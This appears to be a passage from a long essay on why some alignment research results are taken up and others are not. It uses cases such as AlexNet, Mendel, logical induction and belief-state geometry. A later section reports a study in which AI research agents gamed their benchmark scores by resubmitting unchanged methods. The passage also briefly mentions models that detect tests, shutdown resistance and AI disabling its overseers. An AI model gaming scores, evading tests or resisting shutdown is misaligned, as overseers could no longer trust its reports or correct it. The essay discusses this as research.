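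Franklin's success raises another difficulty for Kwa, because a school can create a problem that its rivals come to share, as well as solve one they already recognise. Electrical researchers in 1740 would not have listed the Leyden jar, which did not yet exist, among their most important problems. Once believers in the fluid theory had made one, researchers from any school could build their own, and they all had to explain how it worked. Nollet, who became Franklin's most stubborn opponent, used one in 1746 to send a shock through 180 soldiers.

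Wentworth and Kwa disagree less than Kwa's post suggests. Wentworth also tells newcomers to ask what the most important problems in the field are and how they will solve them, questions he takes from the mathematician Richard Hamming. He and Kwa disagree about whose answers count. In *The Plan*, Wentworth writes that people don't yet know the most important questions to ask about alignment. If he is right, a researcher who consults five schools may come away with five confused lists. But when Wentworth chooses his own problem, the other schools will still judge the result by the problems they recognise. Kwa better explains what wins over rivals, but he mentions only briefly the years of work needed before that is possible, which Wentworth describes.

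### A fast adoption and a slow one

Computer vision changed direction unusually fast after 2012. Researchers had been running an annual contest based on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Each program learned from about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, then made five guesses at the category of each new picture. The organisers counted an error only if all five were wrong.

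Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition competition with a neural network later called AlexNet. Its error rate was 15.3 per cent, while the runner-up's was 26.2 per cent. The previous year's winner had an error rate of 25.8 per cent, so the best of the older methods had more or less stopped improving.

Networks of this type dated from the 1980s, but most vision researchers had preferred to design by hand the visual features their programs looked for. They could not easily dismiss the result, because they had chosen the contest and its scoring themselves. But at the workshop that followed, they debated whether it would extend to object detection, which also requires locating each object. Ross Girshick, who had helped develop the leading older detection method, tested this with Jitendra Malik and two colleagues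 at Berkeley. They adapted the network and improved on the best previous score on a standard detection benchmark by more than 30 per cent in relative terms. By the 2013 contest, most teams were using networks like AlexNet.

This is one of the best examples of Kwa's account. An outsider school solved a problem that its rivals had set. A rival then named a harder problem, and researchers trained in the older methods solved that one with the new tool. The tool was also easy to get, because Krizhevsky had trained the network in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games, and he released his code.

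Researchers copied AlexNet's details along with its main idea, and some of those details turned out to be unimportant. One was local response normalisation, a step that damps a neuron's output when its neighbours are very active. Krizhevsky and his colleagues had measured an accuracy gain of a little over one percentage point from it, and others built it into their own networks. In 2014 Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman reported that it did not improve their networks' accuracy and used more memory and computing time.

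Gregor Mendel had a much longer wait. In 1866 he published his experiments on peas in the journal of a natural history society in Brünn, now Brno. He had crossed round-seeded plants with wrinkled-seeded ones. The resulting seeds were all round, but when he grew them and let the plants fertilise themselves, he got 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. He explained this by supposing that each plant carries two factors for seed shape and passes on one at random. If both parents carry one round factor, R, and one wrinkled factor, w, the four equally likely combinations are RR, Rw, wR and ww. Only ww gives a wrinkled seed, so the expected ratio is 3 to 1.

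Mendel's pea paper appeared in a journal that went to more than a hundred libraries and societies, and he sent copies to other scientists, so people could have found it. He also corresponded for years with Carl Nägeli, a leading botanist in Munich, who encouraged him to work on hawkweeds. Hawkweeds mostly produce seeds without fertilisation, so the offspring are usually copies of the mother and Mendel's ratios don't appear. Few people cited the pea paper until 1900, when Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak each published similar results and drew attention to it.

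Some historians think Mendel's first readers took his paper as a contribution to an older debate about whether plant hybrids could become new species. By 1900, biologists had watched chromosomes divide and wanted to know how discrete units might pass from parent to offspring. Mendel's paper answered that question, and they had new experiments of their own to compare with it.

Mendel's work had merit, but in 1866 hardly any scientist granted that he had solved something hard, so it is not an example of an impressive result that others failed to adopt. Kwa's advice would not have helped him much, because few of his contemporaries had the problem he solved best. Being neglected does not make a researcher more likely to be another Mendel, though his case is sometimes used to comfort neglected researchers. Scientists have ignored many other papers since 1866, and nobody went back to most of them.

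### Logical induction

Logical induction is a better example of a result that researchers admired but did not adopt. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet had time to prove or refute.

Ordinary probability theory cannot represent uncertainty about a mathematical fact that someone hasn't yet worked out. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This is then a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A perfectly rational reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything. But a person who hasn't worked out the digit would sensibly give it a 10 per cent chance of being 7.

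Garrabrant and his colleagues treated a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 30 per cent today, traders can buy or sell its share for 30 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves one theorem after another.

Their criterion is that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market. A trader is *efficiently computable*, roughly, if a program can work out its orders for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, notes that the definition doesn't depend on this exact limit. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed amount while its possible gains grow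 without limit. A gain or loss is possible if it occurs under at least one assignment of true and false that is consistent with what deduction has established so far.

Suppose that a sentence and its negation both cost 30 cents every day. A trader can buy one share of each for 60 cents, and one of the two must be worth $1. The trader makes 40 cents a day at no risk, without knowing what the sentence says. Prices that satisfy the criterion cannot allow this forever, so the two prices must eventually add up to $1. Each price must also eventually settle down, because if it kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, another trader could keep buying low and selling high.

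The researchers also found an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day it combines the orders of a growing list of traders into those of a single trader, limiting how much each can lose. It then searches for prices at which this combined trader would gain almost nothing, whatever turned out to be true. The combined trader can gain at most 1/2 on the first day, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third, and so on. These gains never total more than 1, so no trader on the list can make unlimited profits.

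One difficulty is a sentence that refers to its own price, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If traders bought it whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold it otherwise, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore required orders to change continuously with the price, which guarantees a stable price close to 50 cents. This lets the reasoner hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without paradox. MIRI badly wanted this ability for agents that reason about themselves.

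A reasoner that meets this one criterion learns to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to each possible value of a distant digit of π, if no fast method predicts such digits. It can also recognise a pattern in mathematical truths long before anyone could prove the individual cases. Garrabrant and colleagues collected a list of properties that earlier writers thought good reasoning should have, some dating from 1950, and showed that any reasoner meeting the criterion has many of them.

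*Logical Induction* calls its own algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm is extremely slow, and no computable formula can give how long it will take to become confident of a provable sentence. It cannot decide which questions are worth thinking about. The paper also gives no guarantee that the algorithm will reason sensibly about what would follow if a false mathematical claim were true, which an agent may need to do when it considers actions it is not going to take.

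### How far others took it up

When MIRI announced the paper to potential donors in 2016, it pointed to discussions on two mathematics blogs. A critic replied that this was weak evidence that outsiders admired the work, because the bloggers already had connections with MIRI.

Better evidence comes from MIRI's largest grant-maker, Open Philanthropy. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), it reported that a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had given logical induction a "very positive review". It had previously found nobody of that standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Largely because of the review, it increased its support from $500,000 for one year to $3.75 million over three. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the value of MIRI's research, given most of its technical advisers' opinions, but it saw a non-trivial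 chance that this unusual work would turn out to be extremely valuable.

Daniel Dewey, who led the funder's work on technical AI safety, put his own estimate at about 10 per cent. He thought that advanced AI would probably not be understandable in MIRI's terms, and that learning from human judgments looked more promising. Some of MIRI's other ideas, such as corrigibility, had attracted academic researchers, which suggested to him that MIRI's odd style and distance from universities could not fully explain why so few people worked on its theory of agents. But he was prepared to believe that philosophers had neglected MIRI's good work on decision theory partly for social reasons.

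In the paper's acknowledgements, Garrabrant and colleagues thank Paul Christiano and Jan Leike for comments and discussions, and the paper cites an earlier proposal by Christiano for handling the same problem. Both men were therefore well placed to understand logical induction. Within a year they had published the central paper on learning from human preferences, and neither made logical induction the basis of his later work. They may well have admired the mathematics, but it did not solve the problem that worried them most.

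In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach of logical induction from beliefs to decisions, in a theory of agents that learn to choose well without knowing every logical truth. Demski had worked at MIRI, but Conitzer was an established computer scientist, so the idea had spread beyond MIRI. Still, ten years after it appeared, logical induction is an exemplar only for a small group of theorists. It has not changed how most alignment researchers work, and no standard method of training or testing language models relies on it.

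Garrabrant and colleagues' list of desirable properties shows that they did consider what other people wanted. They took problems that philosophers and logicians had recognised for decades and solved several at once, which is close to what Kwa recommends. But most other alignment researchers did not share those problems.

### A theory that others could test

A more recent theoretical result reached experimenters sooner. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that physicists developed for chaotic systems, to predict the shape of a pattern inside a trained network. They then looked for that pattern.

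Their training data came from hidden Markov models. Such a model is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to another state, with fixed probabilities. One simple model cycles through three states, emitting a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 chosen at random.

An observer who sees only the symbols has to work out which state the model is in. If b(i) is the observer's belief that the model is in state i, then after seeing symbol x the new belief in state j is

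b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) P(x, j | i) / P(x)

where P(x, j | i) is the chance that a model in state i emits x and moves to j, and P(x) is the total chance of seeing x. In the simple model, call the state that emits 0 Z, the one that emits 1 W, and the random one R. The observer starts with a belief of 1/3 in each and sees a 1. It came from W with probability 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, or from R with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. W leads to R and R leads to Z, so the observer now believes 2/3 in R and 1/3 in Z. A second 1 could only have come from R, and the observer can be sure that the next symbol is 0.

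If the second symbol is 0 instead, the observer gives Z and W a probability of 1/2 each and predicts that 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next. The observer made the same prediction at the start, but with different beliefs. The theory implies that a good predictor should distinguish these two situations because they lead to different predictions later on, even though language models learn by predicting the next symbol and that prediction is the same in both.

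With three hidden states, every possible set of beliefs is a point in a triangle. For one model with three symbols, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on this model's output. They then used linear regression to look for a two-dimensional view of its 64-dimensional activations that matched the observer's beliefs, and they found the fractal there.

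Regression can produce misleading patterns, so a result as striking as a fractal needs controls. The fractal appeared gradually during training, and it remained when the researchers fitted the regression to 20 per cent of the examples and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled which beliefs went with which inputs, the fractal collapsed to a point at the centre of the triangle.

The researchers used another model to test whether the network represented more than it needed to predict the next symbol. This model emits two random bits, then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. It leads to 36 different sets of beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between points in the network matched distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched differences between next-symbol predictions much less well (R²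 = 0.31). The beliefs were spread over several layers, and the researchers could recover them properly only by combining all of those layers.

The theory's prediction of the shape could easily have failed, but it succeeded. However, these models had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, while language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 symbols. For natural language, nobody can calculate an ideal observer's beliefs, and the network would have too few dimensions to store them all. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the network updates its beliefs as the formula describes. So far, the result matters more as a demonstration that this sort of theory can make definite predictions about trained networks than as a tool for making one safe.

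Other people could start work on it immediately. In June 2024 the organisations behind the research helped run a hackathon, a short contest of small projects. One entrant, Keenan Pepper, found the same pattern in recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. Another, Rick Goldstein, set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved the 36-belief task without storing the beliefs in a way that linear regression could find. This showed that a network can solve the task without the arrangement that training had produced.

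Like good early work on an exemplar, both projects took a solved case to a new one and found out which parts of the solution were necessary. But the contest, which the idea's originators helped to organise, shows only that newcomers can use the idea, not that established researchers will change direction for it. Shai and co-author Paul Riechers have continued the programme at their own organisation, Simplex, while most interpretability researchers carry on with other methods.

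### What adoption needs besides merit

These results differ most clearly in whether other people already cared about the problem. AlexNet won a contest that its rivals had designed. Biologists took up Mendel's work only once they were asking the same question. Logical induction answered a question that many alignment researchers considered irrelevant, while Shai and colleagues addressed what a network represents, which interpretability researchers were already arguing about.

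Cheap replication also helps, but it wasn't enough for logical induction. Checking a proof takes no special hardware, but readers first had to learn the theory from a paper of well over a hundred pages, and few would spend that much time on a problem they did not have. A sceptic could run AlexNet's code and see the error rate fall before understanding why. Mendel's readers could have repeated his experiments in a garden, but each generation of peas took a season, and hawkweeds would have given them the wrong answer.

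Krizhevsky's code let others use his result without rebuilding it. Experimenters never had anything similar for logical induction, though its inventors suggested how someone might provide it. They proposed choosing a limited subject, using only very fast traders, finding approximate prices with ordinary machine learning methods, and testing whether the resulting program learned to respect logical patterns. They wrote that this "remains to be tested", and it never became a standard experiment. Tools also have a drawback, because people will adopt whatever comes with them. Local response normalisation spread because it was part of a package that worked.

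It also seems to matter a great deal that some of the problems an achievement leaves for others are small enough for a beginner to finish. A capable newcomer can answer "Does this also happen in a recurrent network?" in a short contest. The main open questions about logical induction were much harder. One was how to reason about impossible situations, which philosophers had struggled with for decades, and a new student could easily spend a year on it and have nothing to show.

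These conclusions are tentative because they rest on a few cases whose outcomes everyone already knew. Someone could test them by having independent readers score a set of alignment results from one year for shared problems, cost, tools and beginners' tasks, then checking which results researchers were using five years later.

Theorists also argue that wide adoption isn't always necessary. Interpretability may need many people to connect concepts with their representations in real models, but ten very good people might be enough to make progress on a mathematical foundation. They say anyone who asks the right questions will look for this work, whether or not it is famous. The reply is that fame helps to attract those ten people, and that a company about to build a dangerous system may not look for their work at all. It is more likely to use alignment research it already knows and respects.

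Adam Shai wrote that people who disagree with the mainstream approach to alignment have to show that theirs works, or do the job better. His comment circulated during a quarrel over Wentworth's dismissal of most current alignment research. Shai thinks the mainstream has earned its position because it "actually does stuff", such as finding structure in real networks and demonstrating worrying behaviour. He also thinks that turning an idea into an experiment or a concrete model protects its inventor from self-deception, since it is easy to fall in love with a beautiful philosophical idea. He warned dissenters, including himself, against becoming permanent outsiders who say interesting things but make no real progress.

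Shai's advice carries some weight because he has followed it himself. It also fits the history of AlexNet, whose inventors had believed in neural networks for years but persuaded few vision researchers until they won the contest.

Some theorists answer that the hardest problems in alignment concern minds that don't exist yet, so a demand for working demonstrations favours whatever can be shown on today's systems. They add that the field can't wait decades for the right experiment. This is a serious objection to making present usefulness the only standard, but it doesn't excuse theorists from connecting their work to real systems at all. A theory of future minds will often imply something about present ones or about a simplified model. Shai and his colleagues found such an implication in a theory that physicists had developed for other purposes. The inventors of logical induction had described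 an experiment that would have been worth running properly.

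## Disagreement about the problem and the lack of clear feedback

AlexNet quickly persuaded rival researchers because the computer vision field accepted the ImageNet contest's score as a measure of progress. Alignment researchers have no such score and disagree about what would count as success, which may be why no approach has won over the field.

Early in 2023 Nate Soares wrote that alignment researchers "don't seem to stack". If they did, a team four times the size would finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each strong newcomer set off in a new direction. Paul Christiano's work did not speed up Eliezer Yudkowsky's, and John Wentworth's sped up neither. A leader might find one or two people who saw the problem the same way, and with good support might work about twice as fast, but he saw little gain beyond that. He thought this was normal for a new field, but it worried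 him because he expected the work to need a lot of time.

A toy model that he had published the year before shows why. Suppose that aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that people can do side by side, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people help, so the whole job takes at least 25 years. If the AI is 26 years away, the field could finish with a year to spare. If a piece of research brings the AI two years closer, the field finishes at least a year too late, even if that research also completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured how much of alignment research cannot be sped up by adding people.

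One respondent accepted Soares's examples but denied that they were typical. Several groups were already working on mechanistic interpretability and several on scalable oversight, and both areas had grown a lot in a couple of years. The respondent knew that Soares thought less of these two areas, but also suggested that if someone pursues a direction for years without recruiting anybody, the direction may not be very productive.

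The later history of sparse autoencoders partly supports both sides. Interpretability groups were able to divide the work because they shared a measure of success, but that measure turned out to be a poor one. People who agree on a measure can work faster together, but they may be working on the wrong thing.

### What counts as alignment work

In 2026 two safety researchers wrote on LessWrong that almost nobody was working on alignment. They had been talking to someone who assumed that much of the field was trying to work out directly how to align superintelligent AI. They listed the people they knew of who were doing this, and wrote that most other safety researchers did indirect work such as testing for dangerous abilities, control, policy and demonstrations of misbehaviour. They did not call this a mistake, and said that neither of them worked on alignment either. They later described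 the post's original title as unnecessarily provocative.

Christiano replied with an estimate that a few hundred people did direct alignment work, which was fewer than one might think but far more than almost nobody. He counted people who align existing models, because he expected many of their techniques and lessons to remain important as AI improved. He accepted that researchers had invested much more in incremental improvements than in methods meant to work at any level of capability, but said that many of them hoped to align slightly superhuman systems and continue from there. He thought it would stretch the definition to say that this wasn't alignment work, even if it might fail later.

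Christiano shared some of the theorists' views. He had founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theoretical group, and considered its work some of the most promising on the hard conceptual problems. He thought machine learning researchers and policymakers undervalued such work, and he saw a real chance that other methods would break down if AI progress suddenly accelerated. But he had heard the usual arguments for dismissing incremental research many times and found them unpersuasive.

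Other people questioned the post's criteria for which research counted. One asked why research on debate at Google DeepMind counted when other work on current models did not, since debate would also stop working at some point. Another pointed out that the post treated "aligned with human values" and "follows human instructions" as alternatives, although they are quite different aims. A model that had a secret goal of filling the world with paperclips, but never acted on it, would achieve only the second. Someone else proposed the name "meta-alignment" for work meant to help other people solve alignment later.

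Whether people see RLHF, for example, as a partial solution depends on whether they expect today's methods to help with much more capable systems. Those who expect these methods to fail see RLHF as a solution to a different problem. Better results on current models cannot persuade them, because they never doubted that RLHF could work on those models.

### How much is already solved

The same prediction divides people who do work on current models. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article from early 2026, describes several researchers who had become much less worried. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. In January David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to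 5–8 per cent. He assumed no further progress on alignment when making the new estimate.

Garriga-Alonso mainly argues that people can fail at alignment many times, learn from the failures and still be all right. He thinks no new model will suddenly give itself or its owner a decisive advantage, because frontier models need enormous amounts of capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far improved smoothly from one model to the next. He also thinks models learn to understand human values well from their training text.

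Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agrees that companies can improve their safeguards a little with each model. But he told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that looks for weaknesses in alignment methods, thinks the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt says scalable oversight has worked better than he expected, but he expects a lot to break once models far exceed human ability. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, believes safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer.

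The interviewees mostly agree about how present models behave but disagree about how far the results extend, so more experiments of the usual sort on those models may not bring them much closer together. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, some months after these interviews, shows the difficulty. People discovered it, published reports and changed their safeguards, and Garriga-Alonso's argument allows for failures like that. Only a failure too large to recover from would seriously challenge his argument, and that evidence would come too late to be useful.

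### Research that only argument can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this difficulty in a 2025 essay on whether AI systems could safely take over alignment research. He sorts research by how people check it. In some work, people can measure improvement with a single number, such as how accurately a language model predicts internet text. In sciences like biology, people also have to judge whether an experiment was designed well and what the result means, but they can run more experiments. Mathematicians can check their work with proofs. Carlsmith calls work "conceptual research" when neither experiments nor formal methods help much. People think about the question, argue and come to a view, but never see the answer. Examples include philosophy, futurism and some political debates.

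Carlsmith calls research conceptual if people can't check it with mathematics or observation, however much thinking it took. Einstein's relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because people could check it with mathematics and observation. In alignment, he includes the early proposals for iterated amplification and debate, descriptions of how AI might become dangerous, and overall plans for making it safe. Some of these become testable as AI improves. Debate became at least partly testable once language models could argue well enough for people to judge them.

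Carlsmith thinks that humans have a fairly weak record of judging conceptual research, because disagreements about it are common and last a long time. A commenter on his essay suggested an explanation. In any science, a few people work out what is going on from indirect evidence, and many others don't believe them. Supporters of plate tectonics could go to the Mid-Atlantic Ridge and collect more direct evidence until the doubters gave in. Philosophers have no equivalent way to prove a bad idea wrong, so it can survive indefinitely, and its supporters may rise to senior positions and hire people who agree with them.

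Alignment theorists and experimenters both do conceptual research. They produce results that anyone with the training can check, but then have to argue about whether the results matter. Mathematicians can check the proofs in *Logical Induction*, but no proof shows that the theory will help align a real system. OpenAI's experiments showed that people preferred InstructGPT's answers, but the experiments couldn't show whether the method would work on a model more capable than the people judging it.

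Another commenter objected that all science depends on conceptual work, and gave the example of how long certain neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed. Some published figures are roughly 1 millisecond and others roughly 10. The commenter believed that the lower figure instead measured how long the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between two nerve cells. Someone who only repeated the measurements would keep getting both numbers and might decide that biology is messy. Carlsmith replied that once somebody suggests which assumption is mistaken, an experiment can test it. The commenter still objected that, although a person can usually confirm a missing idea that an AI reviewer points out in a paper, there is no way to check a reviewer's report that nothing is missing.

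This objection seems right, and it also applies to human reviewers. The experiments on sparse autoencoders worked as intended, but people misunderstood what the scores measured.

Sometimes researchers know which experiment would settle a question but cannot safely run it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) compare alignment with physics in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and they gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Their mistake lost them time but did no great harm. The equivalent experiment for a very capable AI would be to put it where it could cause a catastrophe and see whether it did. Researchers therefore have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internals and experiments on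 weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the system they care about.

Researchers also have to combine the results of different tests. Suppose a company has three tests, each of which misses a dangerous model 10 per cent of the time. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If they always fail together, perhaps because the model detects that it is being tested, the chance is one in ten. Two researchers could therefore accept every test result and still disagree by a factor of a hundred about the remaining risk.

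Bowkis and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute think this sort of judgment causes much of the danger in letting AI systems do alignment research. They argue that if people train a research agent on human approval, its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers miss, even if the agent isn't hostile.

### How machine learning reached agreement

Machine learning once had a similar problem, and researchers worked around it without agreeing on the fundamentals. From the 1950s to the 1980s, AI researchers had rival theories of intelligence and no common way to compare them. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the later dominance of deep learning to a change in how researchers evaluated one another's work.

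Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how large funders, especially the American defence research agency DARPA, began in the late 1980s to ask for measurable progress on well-defined tasks. Researchers then only had to show that their program did better than someone else's, without settling what intelligence was.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) divides a benchmark of this kind into four parts: a task, a dataset split into training and test examples, a scoring method, and a public table of results. In the MNIST benchmark, for instance, the task is to recognise handwritten digits, and the score is the share of digits a program identifies correctly. Two people can disagree completely about how recognition works and still accept the result.

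These scores could overcome strong prejudice. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a lot of stigma around deep learning. He thinks that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept it, and might still not have accepted it.

But agreement also led to what Koch and Peterson call an "epistemic monoculture". They credit it with great achievements, but argue that the concentration on ever-larger models has also kept AI from overcoming old weaknesses, including the difficulty of explaining what a model does. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports their view that when only record scores lead to prestigious publications, researchers are safest making small improvements to proven methods. Several other approaches, such as Bayesian networks and support vector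 machines, faded quickly around 2014. Koch and Peterson blame this partly on benchmarks that suited deep learning, where researchers could reliably get better scores by building larger models.

Benchmarks had earlier worked against deep learning. Lotfi and colleagues point out that support vector machines looked stronger than neural networks on the tests of the late 1990s, and many researchers switched to them. Neural machine translation existed by 1997 but did not start winning on benchmarks until about 2014, when people had the data and computing power to make it work. In both cases the scores accurately measured how well a method worked at the time, but they were a poor guide to how much it could improve.

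Lotfi and colleagues doubt that this solution will work for alignment. A photograph either contains a bird or it doesn't, and the rules of Go are set before anyone plays, but people have to decide together what "aligned" or "interpretable" should mean, and they have not agreed. They argue that in a pre-paradigmatic field, benchmarks speed up progress towards whichever definition happens to catch on first.

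This is convincing for questions about whose values an AI should follow, but it fits the disputes described above less well. Christiano and his critics could probably agree that an AI which disables its overseers and takes over a company is misaligned. They disagree about which methods would prevent that in a system nobody has built yet. That question has a factual answer, but they lack a safe way to find it.

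### What automated researchers can do with a score

Research can move very quickly when a failure is already measurable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned agents based on the company's model Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten failures. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and following instructions hidden in a document.

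For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents then tried again. They could see one another's results and code but not the test questions, and the rules forbade them to copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

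On each benchmark, the score was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that the method had closed:

c = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap, so c = 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of c₁ × c₂ × c₃. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third would average 60 per cent, but its geometric mean would be zero. Using the geometric mean stopped the agents from concentrating on the easiest test. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

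The agents found methods that helped with all ten failures. Anthropic reports that these methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. The leading methods also improved results on benchmarks the agents had not been told about. Chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models nearly always did better than the originals.

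For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their proposals covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on every failure. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap and the human proposals 20 per cent. These averages are a little misleading, because the best human proposal did far better than the average one. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over that proposal at only 20 per cent.

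Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair contest, because the people submitted a proposal without seeing any scores, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150. But that difference makes the study more useful as evidence about feedback. On four failures, at least one human proposal improved the score without damaging the model. The agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best human proposal on those four, so their early attempts were worse than it, and they won because they could keep trying and find out what worked.

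The agents also seem to have built on one another's work, or "stacked" in Soares's sense. On sycophancy, they closed 23.3 per cent of the gap when they could read one another's results and 17.1 per cent when the researchers prevented this. There was only one run of each kind, so the difference may be due to chance. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no detectable difference.

The agents also tended to propose similar methods. Of the methods they proposed for sycophancy, 98 per cent used the same basic technique, which was already prominent in the literature. Across the ten failures, the variety of methods fell slightly while scores rose. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

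In a further experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 per cent of the gap using only about 2,400 training examples, while the version Anthropic released closed 72 per cent. But Sonnet 5 had been improving its results on the same kind of simulated audit that produced the final score, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

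The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title replaces "reliably" with "well-characterized", which is more accurate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can't work on a failure that is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They also did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

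Soares could accept all of this without changing his mind. In his toy model, the agents might finish the 900 years of divisible work in a few weeks, but the field would still need 25 years for the rest. To answer him, someone would have to show that agents can also shorten the slow pieces, or that the slow pieces don't exist. Carlsmith hopes agents can shorten them. He thinks that if AI systems can do the experimental part of alignment research, people could use them to test and improve ways of judging the conceptual part. The agents in this study did not attempt to test or improve such methods.

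### Theory written for a different machine

Some people think theorists lost their audience for a simpler reason. During the 2026 argument about who works on alignment, one commenter wrote that theory was in a slump because it was hard to see where it fitted in with language models. Theorists had assumed that people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it, and had hoped this understanding would also show how to steer it. Then companies built very capable systems mostly by trial and error, with huge amounts of data and computing power. On this view, it was natural for alignment researchers to work the same way.

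The shutdown problem from 2015 is how to build a machine that neither prevents nor seeks its own shutdown. The proposed correction, θ, was a term that designers would add to the machine's utility function. A language model has no utility function that its designers wrote down, so there is nowhere to add θ. Designers could add a similar term to the training rewards, but the trained model might not pursue exactly what those rewards measured. The problem still makes sense for a language model, but the mathematics no longer gives designers a way to approach it.

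Language models also made it look easier to get an AI to understand human values. In 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether anyone could do this. As Transformer explains, the most impressive systems of that period learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself, and it was hard to see how such a system would learn what people care about. A language model learns much of this from human writing. Researchers at MIRI, however, had always expected a sufficiently capable machine to understand human values, and worried instead that it would have no reason to act on them.

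Christiano rejected the claim that language models had surprised theorists. He quoted his own argument for prosaic AI from ten years earlier and wrote that many people in theoretical alignment had long believed such models could lead to general intelligence. ARC's theory was meant for these models from the start. He gave another reason why incremental work had become more popular: as AI improves, the problems of current systems come to resemble the long-run problems people worried about, so working on current problems directly looks more worthwhile.

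The commenters then argued about whether other technologies had begun with theory or trial and error. People canned food successfully decades before anyone had a germ theory of disease, but someone who knew about germs could have got it right the first time. The builders of the first nuclear reactor had to find many of the numbers they needed by experiment, though they already understood that a chain reaction would grow exponentially past a certain point. Trial and error works well if society can survive the errors. For example, the development of explosives continued after an explosion at Alfred Nobel's laboratory killed five people. Whether trial and error is good enough for AI depends on how bad the first serious failure is, and Garriga-Alonso and his critics disagree about that.

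The change from designed agents to language models helps explain why so few people took up agent foundations, but not why nothing else has won general agreement. Leike, Greenblatt and Garriga-Alonso have all worked on language models, yet disagree about how much remains to be solved.

AI systems are also changing again. Companies now train language models to act on their own for long periods and reward them for succeeding, the kind of training that prompted Christiano's warning of September 2026. An agent that tries to get as much reward as it can resembles the factory machine of 2015 more than a chatbot does. Some of the old theory may therefore become relevant, but its supporters would still have to show that it predicts what these agents do.

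## Selection, incentives and recruitment

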